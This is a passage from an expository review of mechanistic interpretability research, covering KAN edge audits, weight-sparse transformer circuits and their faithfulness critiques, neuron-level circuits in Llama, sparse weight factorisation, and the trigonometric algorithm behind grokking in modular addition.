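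A small basis may not be the only reason that KAN curves resemble one another. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) reports that edge functions showed limited variety, even though the polynomials they were built from could have produced a much broader range of shapes. These networks classified images of handwritten digits, and widening the hidden layer from 64 to 256 units mostly added more curves of the same kinds. The paper concludes that naming a separate expression for every edge would be impractical at scale, but it does not rule out symbolic descriptions of individual edges. Grouping similar curves might shorten the list of expressions, but a researcher would still have to work out what hundreds of thousands of connections do together.

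### A close fit is not a law

Suppose an edge has learned the curve sin x from inputs between −1 and 1. On that range, the cubic x − x³/6 is never off by more than about 0.008, and its R² is about 0.99998. But at x = 3 the cubic gives −1.5, while the sine gives 0.14. Even the best straight line has an R² of about 0.998 between −1 and 1, so it would also pass the test at 0.99. We therefore cannot tell from the fit whether the function is periodic, keeps falling as x grows, or is a straight line.

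Calling an expression a law implies that it will hold outside the data used to find it, or at least that its form reflects something about how the quantity arises. R² on the sampled range tests neither. Alves and Vicente describe their fits as approximations on the observed domain, not as the discovery of symbolic laws. *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* (2026) is similarly cautious about much smaller KANs trained to solve an equation from fluid dynamics. It fits each edge with eight candidate functions, allowing shifts and stretches, and reports the best one with its R². Its stated aim is to see whether an edge is close to a simple formula, which R² can measure.

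If ordinary text keeps an edge's input between −1 and 1, the sine and the cubic predict practically the same behaviour, so a researcher can use either. The choice starts to matter when unusual text pushes the input out of that range, which is also when a safety researcher would most like a reliable prediction. The network might then follow neither expression, because each spline term is zero outside a limited interval, and far enough from the grid only a multiple of the base function remains.

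Each curve's fit is also scored separately, as in edge-by-edge symbolification, and here there is no target formula against which to check for errors. A researcher who replaced 300 curves in the model with their approximations would have to measure the loss again.

### Pruning and replacement

The audit was more useful for finding connections the model could do without. Alves and Vicente ranked all the edges by activity and set the weakest to zero. They could remove 20–25% of the edges before validation loss rose by 0.005. For comparison, they removed hidden units from an ordinary model, ranking the units by how strongly they responded to data. The losses were as follows:

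| Share removed | KAN edges, least active first | KAN edges, at random | Ordinary units, least active first | Ordinary units, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 20% | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.290 | 0.480 | 0.283 | 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.873 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 1.873 | 0.358 | 0.506 |

The contrast between the two KAN columns shows that activity identifies edges that matter. Pruning also raised the KAN's loss slightly less than the ordinary model's, relative to where each started. But the ordinary model started with a lower loss and kept it lower until half the units were gone, so tolerance of pruning is not a special advantage of KANs. The KAN ranking is convenient because it can be computed from the weights alone, without running any text through the model.

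Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, also found that a simple property of the curves can locate important edges. He studied KANs that forecast time series and compared two ways of ranking edges on a weather dataset. One used the difference between a curve's highest and lowest values. The other combined the edge's output on real data with the forecast's sensitivity to that output. Deleting the edges ranked highest by the first method did 20 times as much damage as deleting those ranked highest by the second.

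Neither pruning experiment shows what an edge does. A large effect on the loss shows only that the edge matters, and Alves and Vicente say that claims about circuits would need separate interventions.

If KAN layers worked as well as ordinary feed-forward blocks, developers could build readable models and avoid the problem of transfer. Alves and Vicente tested whether they do on BabyLM, training ten copies of each of four designs with about 13.8 million parameters. The designs were an ordinary block, a gated version of it called SwiGLU, and two KAN variants, one using learned polynomials and the other ratios of polynomials. On BLiMP, a benchmark in which the model must prefer the grammatical sentence in each of 59,875 pairs, average accuracy ranged only from 62.4% to 63.1%. The variant with ratios of polynomials beat the ordinary block by 0.69 points but scored slightly lower than it on a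 supplementary set. On EWoK, a test of world knowledge, every design scored near chance.

This near-tie is only weakly encouraging for interpretability, because both KAN variants keep the two large weight matrices of an ordinary feed-forward block and change only the curve between them. Each hidden unit still applies its curve to a mixture of all the inputs. In the spline KAN from the audit, every curve has a single input, which makes its edges readable and made the audit possible. That model was not among the four, and on a shorter version of the benchmark it scored about 59%, while the four scored about 63%.

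Larger KAN models did worse than ordinary ones. Alves and Vicente trained a model of 125 million parameters that replaced the spline on each edge with a tiny neural network. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 20.96, against 16.58 for an ordinary model of similar size. At 286 million parameters, the better version with ratios of polynomials needed 0.890 bits to encode each byte of text, against 0.846 for the ordinary model. These were single, fairly short runs. Further training brought the KAN variant down to 0.862, but there was no equally long ordinary run to compare it with. These results don't establish that KANs will always fall behind, but they don't support the claim that dense transformers are about to be replaced either.

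### From coordinates to features

Suppose an edge plot shows coordinate 17 of the residual stream affecting coordinate 203 through an S-shaped curve. The plot is accurate, but it explains little unless those coordinates stand for something, and superposition is one reason to expect that they don't. The edge's input also depends on more than coordinate 17, because a normalisation step before each KAN layer rescales every coordinate by an amount that depends on all 384.

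Mysore raises the same objection to interpreting forecasting models from spline plots. In his models, each input to the first KAN layer is a learned mixture of measurements from 16 consecutive time steps, so a plot of the edge function does not show which measurements the edge responds to. He traces the influence of each time step separately, and tests edges by silencing them or by removing only the spline and keeping the base function. On the weather data, removing the spline had at most 41% of the effect of silencing the whole edge. This suggests that much of the edge's effect came from the base function, which people would be unlikely to plot.

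A KAN layer does have one advantage when a researcher already knows the direction in which a feature lies. Write d_j for the entries of that direction. The layer's contribution to the feature is then

Σ_j d_j y_j = Σ_i ψ_i(x_i), with ψ_i(x_i) = Σ_j d_j φ_ji(x_i)

In the audited model, 384 combined curves would describe this contribution exactly, in place of 147,456 separate ones. The inputs are harder to translate. If x_1 is the sum of two feature strengths, a1 + a2, and the edge squares it, the output is

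(a1 + a2)² = a1² + 2 a1 a2 + a2²

Because of the middle term, the effect of one feature depends on the other. The curve takes one coordinate as input, but it is a function of two features, and in superposition a coordinate may represent many more.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tried to connect features directly to curves. They replaced a transformer's feed-forward blocks with KAN layers made of polynomials, then used sparse autoencoders to find features in the model's activations and traced those features back to particular polynomials. On TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, their model reached a validation loss of 2.89, nearly the same as a GPT-2 baseline with more parameters. As is usual with sparse autoencoders, describing an activation with fewer features made the reconstruction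 less accurate.

These results suggest that the combination is feasible, but they don't test whether the traced polynomials explain the features. In the most relevant case study, Adler and colleagues identify polynomials responsible for sentiment and propose editing them to change the model's output, but their abstract reports no measured effect of the edits. A convincing test would compare the edits with equally large changes to other polynomials and check whether anything besides sentiment changed. The features are also uncertain. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders, so an autoencoder trained with another seed might produce features that trace back to different polynomials.

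Cheon (2026) instead puts the splines in the autoencoder. Each feature gets its own learned curve, and SONNY, the weather-prediction model under study, doesn't have to be rebuilt. This makes the method easier to apply to existing networks, but the readable curves are part of the autoencoder, so a researcher still has to show that they describe the model.

None of these formulas describes attention. Alves and Vicente trained one model in which KAN layers also produced the queries and keys. Its loss was 0.2867, compared with 0.2883 when only the feed-forward blocks were KANs, and it took about 45% longer to generate text. Each of its queries and keys is a sum of readable curves, but the model still multiplies queries by keys, so no plot of a single edge shows how strongly one word attends to another.

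## Sparse and dense transformers compared

A weight-sparse transformer has the same attention and feed-forward blocks as an ordinary one and differs mainly in having many more zero weights. Gao and colleagues could therefore train sparse and dense models on the same text, match them on prediction error, and count how many parts each needs for the same small task. No KAN experiment offers such a close comparison. Gao and colleagues also tested two results from sparse models on dense ones.

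### Training with most weights at zero

The sparse models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and they are trained on Python code written by larger language models. At each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights. The training code then keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a connection can return if a later update makes it large enough.

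The models start dense and lose weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training. A hidden unit can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many of them. Gao and colleagues also set about three quarters of the activations at each point to zero.

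When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser by removing more of its weights, its circuits shrank but its predictions got worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

### Pruning the model to one task

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, the correct choice between ".add" and "+=" depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it.

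The nodes they can remove are very fine-grained. A node is a hidden unit, a single channel of an attention head, or a single coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i gets a learned number τ_i, which controls a switch:

x_i → s(τ_i) x_i + (1 − s(τ_i)) μ_i

Here s is 1 when τ_i is positive and 0 otherwise, and μ_i is the node's average activation on the training text, so a node that is switched off stays at its mean. Because s is flat on both sides of its jump, its gradient is no use for training, and the software uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Training adjusts only the switches and minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node that stays on. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

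When a sparse and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary text, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Gao and colleagues also found that removing the circuit from a sparse model and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged its performance on the task.

Part of the sixteenfold gap may come from how the method counts. If a dense model stores the type of quotation mark along a direction that mixes 50 coordinates of the residual stream, the circuit must keep most of the 50, even if the computation is as simple as one that uses a single coordinate. Sparse training removes this penalty by rewarding alignment between concepts and coordinates. The comparison is good evidence that sparse models are easier to read in their own coordinates, but weaker evidence that dense models use more complicated algorithms.

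### How a sparse model closes a string

The clearest circuit decides which quotation mark should close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

In the first step, two hidden units in the earliest feed-forward block respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so its sign shows which type opened the string.

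In the second step, a later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The final position in the text always issues the same positive query, so the head attends to whichever earlier token has a large key, and that is the opening quotation mark. Suppose the text has 20 tokens, the query–key match is 6 for the quotation mark, and it is 0 for the rest. The share of attention on the quotation mark is then

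e^6 / (e^6 + 19) ≈ 0.955

If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about +0.955 or −0.955 to the final position, and the sign determines the answer. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

Gao and colleagues tested the claim about the constant query by holding the query constant across all the training text, which raised the loss by about a sixth as much as deleting it did. They counted 41 edges between the circuit's two hidden units and two attention channels and the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. Because there are so few, they are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without starting from a task. They are less optimistic about bracket counting, where the six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network and the parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. They interpreted three circuits by hand,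 chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a researcher-day.

### An attack that also worked on dense models

The bracket-counting task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The sparse model's circuit contains an attention head that attends almost equally to every earlier token. Its value channel responds to opening brackets, so the head computes roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested.

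This can fail when the text gets longer or contains a stray bracket. In a ten-token text, a flat list gives an average of 1/10 and a nested list gives 2/10, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows until the text has 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and it looks flat. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, and the text grows to 12 tokens, the average is 2/12, or about 0.17, and the list looks nested.

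Gao and colleagues found that both attacks worked on the unpruned sparse model. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability, but they report no such result for the stray bracket.

Gao and colleagues derived a specific weakness from the sparse model's circuit and found it in dense models they had not taken apart. This is the best evidence in the paper that studying a sparse model can teach us something about a dense one, and it shows that the weakness is not a quirk of sparse training. But the evidence from the dense models consists only of wrong answers, which more than one mechanism could produce. For instance, a dense model might count brackets in some other way and lose track over long distances. In the sparse model, the researchers could tie the failure to one channel whose activation shrank as the list grew. To show that the mechanism carries over, they would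 need to find a similar quantity in the dense model and test whether restoring it brings back the right answer.

The other evidence of similarity is also behavioural. The tokens that sparse models predict poorly are largely the ones that dense models predict poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. But two models can predict the same tokens poorly without computing their predictions in the same way.

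### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

To connect sparse and dense models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match a particular dense model layer by layer. A bridge before every attention and feed-forward block has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises hybrid networks, which start in one model and finish in the other, when their predictions differ from the dense model's. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks, but two four-layer models with eight blocks each have 2^8 = 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues train only on hybrids that switch once.

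The bridge then lets a researcher choose one node in the sparse circuit and edit the corresponding direction in the dense model. Let δ_t be the change in the node's activation at token t that would make, say, a double quotation mark look like a single one. The edit to the dense model's activation h_t is

h_t → h_t + α δ_t r

where r is the node's row of the bridge, rescaled to suit the dense model, and α sets the strength from 0 to 1.

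Gao and colleagues report two cases with the same four-layer dense model. In the first, they edited the node for quotation mark type in a double-quoted string, and the dense model's probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, they edited a node that separates lines such as "while True", which need a colon, from lines such as "return True", which end with a new line. The probability of a colon after "return True" rose less steeply, and they describe this as a partial edit.

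These edits show that the dense model uses information that the bridge can locate, but not that it computes this information in the same steps as the sparse model or later reads it through a matching key and value. The two models also agree partly because the sparse model was trained to imitate the dense one, so the bridge cases are weak evidence about whether separately trained models converge on the same circuits. The bracket attack compares models without a bridge between them, but it doesn't examine the dense model's internals. The proxy fidelity problem that Barez and colleagues describe still applies to a bridged model, although the hybrid training makes it a better stand-in than a model that matches only the final outputs.

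### Why sparse training won't reach the largest models

Better engineering could remove only part of the extra compute that weight-sparse models need. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units for such blocks are roughly 16 times as fast as the general-purpose units that scattered weights would need. Gao and colleagues conclude that this inefficiency makes it infeasible to explain an entire existing frontier model with the method. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

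Gao and colleagues would like to build their model organisms up to about the level of GPT-3. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow and important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Both would need much larger circuits than those for punctuation. In a comment on the paper's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

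### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A smaller circuit is better only if the model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer transformers trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main comparison. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a narrower margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked in four ways whether they described the original models.

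The pruning method was first tested on a task that makes no sense. In the ordinary version, the network reads something like "when rita went to the woods" and has to continue with "she", or with "he" for a male name. In the altered version, the correct word is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. No normal language model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task. The difference in size is mildly reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and its existence shows that pruning can create a behaviour as well as isolate one.

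In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name when the model has to choose a pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. This works because pruning kept only value channels that are close to zero except on names, so the average still carries the name's gender. Someone reading the pruned circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, although the full model does find it.

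Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model did not predict which kind of sentence it was. This weakens the check in which Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and saw performance fall. The drop shows that the nodes matter to the full model, but they may do something different there than in the circuit.

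The last test was whether the pruned circuits generalise in the same way as the full model. In prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When he then tried prompts whose names had the same gender, the full model answered 81% correctly, so it could not have been using the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on the new prompts, which means they were using the second rule.

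Drori found one way pruning might give misleading results. A transformer rescales its activations before it predicts a word. Pruning removes most of what the blocks write to the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can look decisive. When he fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits became much larger. Generalisation improved for a model with a residual stream of 3,072 numbers but got worse for one with 1,024, so this correction is not enough.

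These tests do not apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori used shallower models, and he set deleted nodes to zero instead of their means because zeros gave smaller circuits. With means, even the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. He later wondered whether using zeros had made the circuits less faithful. A commenter on the post said that zeros had generally given larger circuits in other experiments, so the effect may depend on the setting.

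Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter standard. It requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any of its normal values, not just its mean, without affecting the result, and that two activations with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. They argued that using means is unlikely to make circuits look much better than they are. Drori's nonsense circuit is a reason to doubt this for any method that optimises which nodes to delete, although he showed it only with deleted nodes set to zero.

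### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Sparse models might still have simpler mechanisms, but we would need a better way to extract them. The sixteenfold figure depends on the same kind of pruning, so it is also uncertain until somebody repeats the comparison with a better method.

A researcher who had seen similar problems in other work replied to the post with a simple explanation. Suppose two nodes push the prediction towards a nonsense word by +3 and −3. They cancel in the full model, which does not favour the word. A pruning method whose target is the nonsense word can keep the first node and delete the second. Networks with more nodes offer more such pairs.

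The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to delete and which to leave running, to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, the adversary would leave the −3 node on, and the preference for the nonsense word would disappear. Because the adversary can also delete nothing, which restores the full model, the circuit's worst-case loss can never be lower than the full model's loss. A circuit therefore cannot pass by doing a task that the full model cannot do.

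The argument gives no such assurance for tasks the model already gets right. For instance, the wrong pronoun rule gives the right answer on every prompt Drori used for pruning. An adversary should make it harder for a circuit to rely on that rule, but only an experiment can show how much harder. An unrestricted adversary might also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the reply recommends making the adversary choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of text.

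In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of an ordinary language model into simple parts. They trained this decomposition against an adversary, requiring that a small share of the parts reproduce the model's behaviour on any given input even when the adversary chooses which of the other parts to remove. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, of which they decomposed only the 28 million outside its embeddings. Their work extends the remedy from sparse models to a small dense one.

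### Small sets of neurons in a dense model

The case for sparse training depends on the assumption that a dense model's own neurons are a poor place to look for circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta with about 459,000 hidden units in its feed-forward blocks. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

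They ranked the hidden units by how much each contributed to the correct choice, kept the top few, and set the rest to their means. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb form. They define faithfulness as

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the preference when every unit is at its mean. If the preference is 6 in the full model, 1 with every unit at its mean and 5.5 with only the circuit running, the score is 0.9. This is a narrower notion than faithfulness to the model's computation, because it measures only how well the circuit preserves an output. Arora and colleagues also check that removing the circuit removes the preference.

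About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Using hidden units right after the activation function, instead of the block's output, made circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the hidden units form a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not. A better method of estimating each unit's contribution also helped. Earlier work had therefore overestimated how tangled dense models are, in part because it used the wrong coordinates.

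The connections in Llama's circuits, however, remain dense. When Arora and colleagues tried to prune the links between the 1,000 strongest units, they needed about 100,000 links to score above 80%. These links are estimates of influence, not single weights, so we can't compare them directly with the nine edges of the string-closing circuit, but no human could read a diagram with 100,000 lines. A short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes these kinds of sparsity. Each of a network's features may be active only occasionally and still connect to most of the others. Forcing weights to zero reduces the number of connections.

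In a second task, Llama has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 units with a strong influence and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. For five of the six groups, raising or lowering the activity changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, turning down a single unit made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

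These interventions are stronger evidence than the descriptions because their effects on the full model match the labels. But the account covers only 23 of the 257 units, and the circuits don't explain how information moves from "Dallas" to the end of the question because they contain no attention nodes. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

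The researcher who suggested the adversary also suspected that recent neuron-level circuits might suffer from cancelling deletions, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it ranks units by estimated contribution instead of searching for the set that minimises the loss. Drori made a similar argument about attribution graphs, which trace influence through a more readable replacement for the feed-forward blocks, though he wanted somebody to test them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* has since found a different fault, using a toy model with a known circuit. A common kind of replacement network can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which preserves the correct output but loses the intermediate reasoning. A method that avoids cancelling deletions can therefore still be unfaithful in other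 ways.

### Factoring dense weights into sparse ones

Another approach is to look for sparse connections in a model that somebody has already trained. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix W by a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. They choose the two matrices to minimise

‖hW − hAB‖²

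on average over typical inputs h. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few coordinates, adds them up with weights, and writes the result to a few others. One of the matrices they factored in GPT-2 Small has about 2.4 million weights. At their standard setting, A and B together have half as many nonzero entries.

In models of up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections to reach the same task performance than circuits from two other decomposition methods. One of those methods was a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, used because the original's error stayed too high for the comparison. Exact factorisations with dense factors also needed more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity rather than from factoring itself. In most of these tests, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in the model.

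They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse factored approximations and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch. Each model had 26.77 million nonzero weights in those matrices. Errors from the approximations accumulated, giving the factored model a loss of 3.90. Adjusting its nonzero entries on more text lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model trained from scratch. The factored model used less than 1% as much text as the other model.

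The circuits from the two models were about equally good on two of the four tasks, choosing a pronoun and continuing a range of years with a later one. On the other two, removing the circuit hurt the factored model but barely hurt the sparse model or even helped it. The comparison isn't a fair test of the models that Gao and colleagues built, even though the result looks bad for sparse training. About a third of the weights in Yan and colleagues' sparse model were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest of Gao and colleagues' models. Yan and colleagues' model also lacked the limit on activations, and they chose its circuits by ranking channels instead of learning switches.

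The factored model is also a stand-in for GPT-2, although a closer one than a sparse model trained from scratch. Yan and colleagues score each circuit against the factored model it came from, so a good score doesn't directly show that the circuit matches GPT-2. Additional training could have lowered the loss while moving the factored model's computation further from GPT-2's. They also warn against treating every unit as independent or as standing for one concept, because units interact when their sum passes through the fixed curve.

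A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives another reason to think that dense models contain simpler structure than is apparent from their weights. It studies virtual weights, the effective connections between parts of a model, and finds that removing the least useful 70% of them raises the loss by only 0.01. But useful and harmful connections occur at every size, so a researcher cannot find the useful ones by keeping the largest. Training a weight-sparse transformer avoids this problem because the model has to learn to work with the large weights alone.

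Bracket counting would be a good task for combining these approaches. Guided by the sparse circuit, a researcher could search the dense models that failed on long lists for a small set of hidden units or factored units whose activity follows the average number of opening brackets. If she found them, she could raise their activity on a long nested list and see whether the model then produced the second closing bracket.

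## The trigonometric algorithm found in small transformers trained on modular addition

Arora and colleagues located the hidden units that help Llama name a state capital, but they did not produce a formula for what those units compute. Researchers have extracted a formula from an ordinary transformer trained on a much smaller problem, modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus p, as hours do on a clock face. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

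Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It had a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. Leaving out layer normalisation simplified the analysis, but nothing else in the design favoured a readable result.

The network trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon memorised these, getting every training pair right and most of the others wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising grokking. According to Barez and colleagues, it also happens outside algorithmic tasks, but the clearest account of what changes inside the network comes from modular addition.

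### Adding numbers as angles

The network receives each number as a token and looks up a learned vector for it. At the start of training, these vectors don't encode which numbers are neighbours. Nanda and colleagues found that the learned vectors arrange the numbers around circles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p, and the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle. Angles repeat after a full turn, so adding them wraps around as modular addition does.

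The attention and feed-forward blocks then combine the two inputs by the angle-addition identities. Write A for the angle w_k a and B for the angle w_k b:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)). With C for the angle w_k c, it can compute this score by a third identity:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

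For a given c, cos C and sin C are constants that the output weights can store, so this last step only requires multiplying by weights and adding. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and chooses the c with the largest total.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4 at frequency 1. The cosine and sine for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43. The identities give

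cos(w_1(a + b)) ≈ (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(w_1(a + b)) ≈ (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the cosine and sine for the number 2. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
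| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, 2 scores highest, 0.38 above the next-highest answers, 1 and 3. At frequency 2, those two answers are further from 2 on the circle and score −0.22. Adding the scores from both frequencies increases the margin to 1.60.

The extra frequencies matter much more when p is large. With p = 113 and frequency 1 alone, the margin is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, so a little noise could change the answer. Switching to another single frequency doesn't help. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113, a full turn. But at frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

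The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.59.

### How attention multiplies

The identities require products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), and a transformer has no component dedicated to multiplying two inputs. Attention can do it because the shares of attention depend on the inputs and also multiply them. Write x for cos(w_k a) and y for cos(w_k b). Suppose that the final position gives a share ½ + α(x − y) of its attention to a and the rest to b, and that the head copies x from a and y from b. Its output is

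(½ + α(x − y)) x + (½ − α(x − y)) y = ½(x + y) + α(x − y)²

The square contains the term −2αxy, which supplies the product. The KAN that Liu and colleagues trained on xy also had to compute its product from squares.

The real heads also mix in sines, but expressions of this kind account for 98% to 99% of the variation in their attention shares. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads multiply in roughly this way, while the other two strengthen the waves already in the embedding. The softmax function, which turns matches into shares of attention, is nonlinear in general but nearly linear on these inputs. Replacing it with a linear function slightly improved the network's predictions.

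### Evidence for the formula

The main tool in the analysis was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 values can be written as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies, but only six frequencies had large components in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The matrix that turns hidden units into output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

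Nanda and colleagues then fitted the activations. Along each of the ten directions, a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Finally, they fitted all 113³ output scores, about 1.4 million numbers, with a weighted sum of five cosines. This sum, with only five constants to fit, explained 95% of the variance.

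They also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 hidden units replaced by their polynomials | 0.00000025 |
| Output scores replaced by the sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Hidden-unit activity kept only along the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Hidden-unit activity removed along the ten directions | 5.27 |

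Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network does worse than that without the ten directions. The small improvements elsewhere in the table suggest that the remainder is mostly noise. They also mean that the formula is incomplete, since the network also does something that makes its predictions slightly worse.

This is better evidence than a good fit to a KAN edge in a language model, because the expressions work when put back into the network and the whole input space is small enough to check. Four more runs with different random seeds also fit the trigonometric algorithm, using three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between runs; for example, one network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

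### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final network's key frequencies, they used two measurements to look for them in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss keeps only the waves at those frequencies in the output, and so measures how well the trigonometric part works by itself. Excluded loss removes those waves and measures how well the rest still predicts the training pairs.

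For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples, and removing the key frequencies barely affected its performance. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the trigonometric circuit was forming throughout this period even though accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

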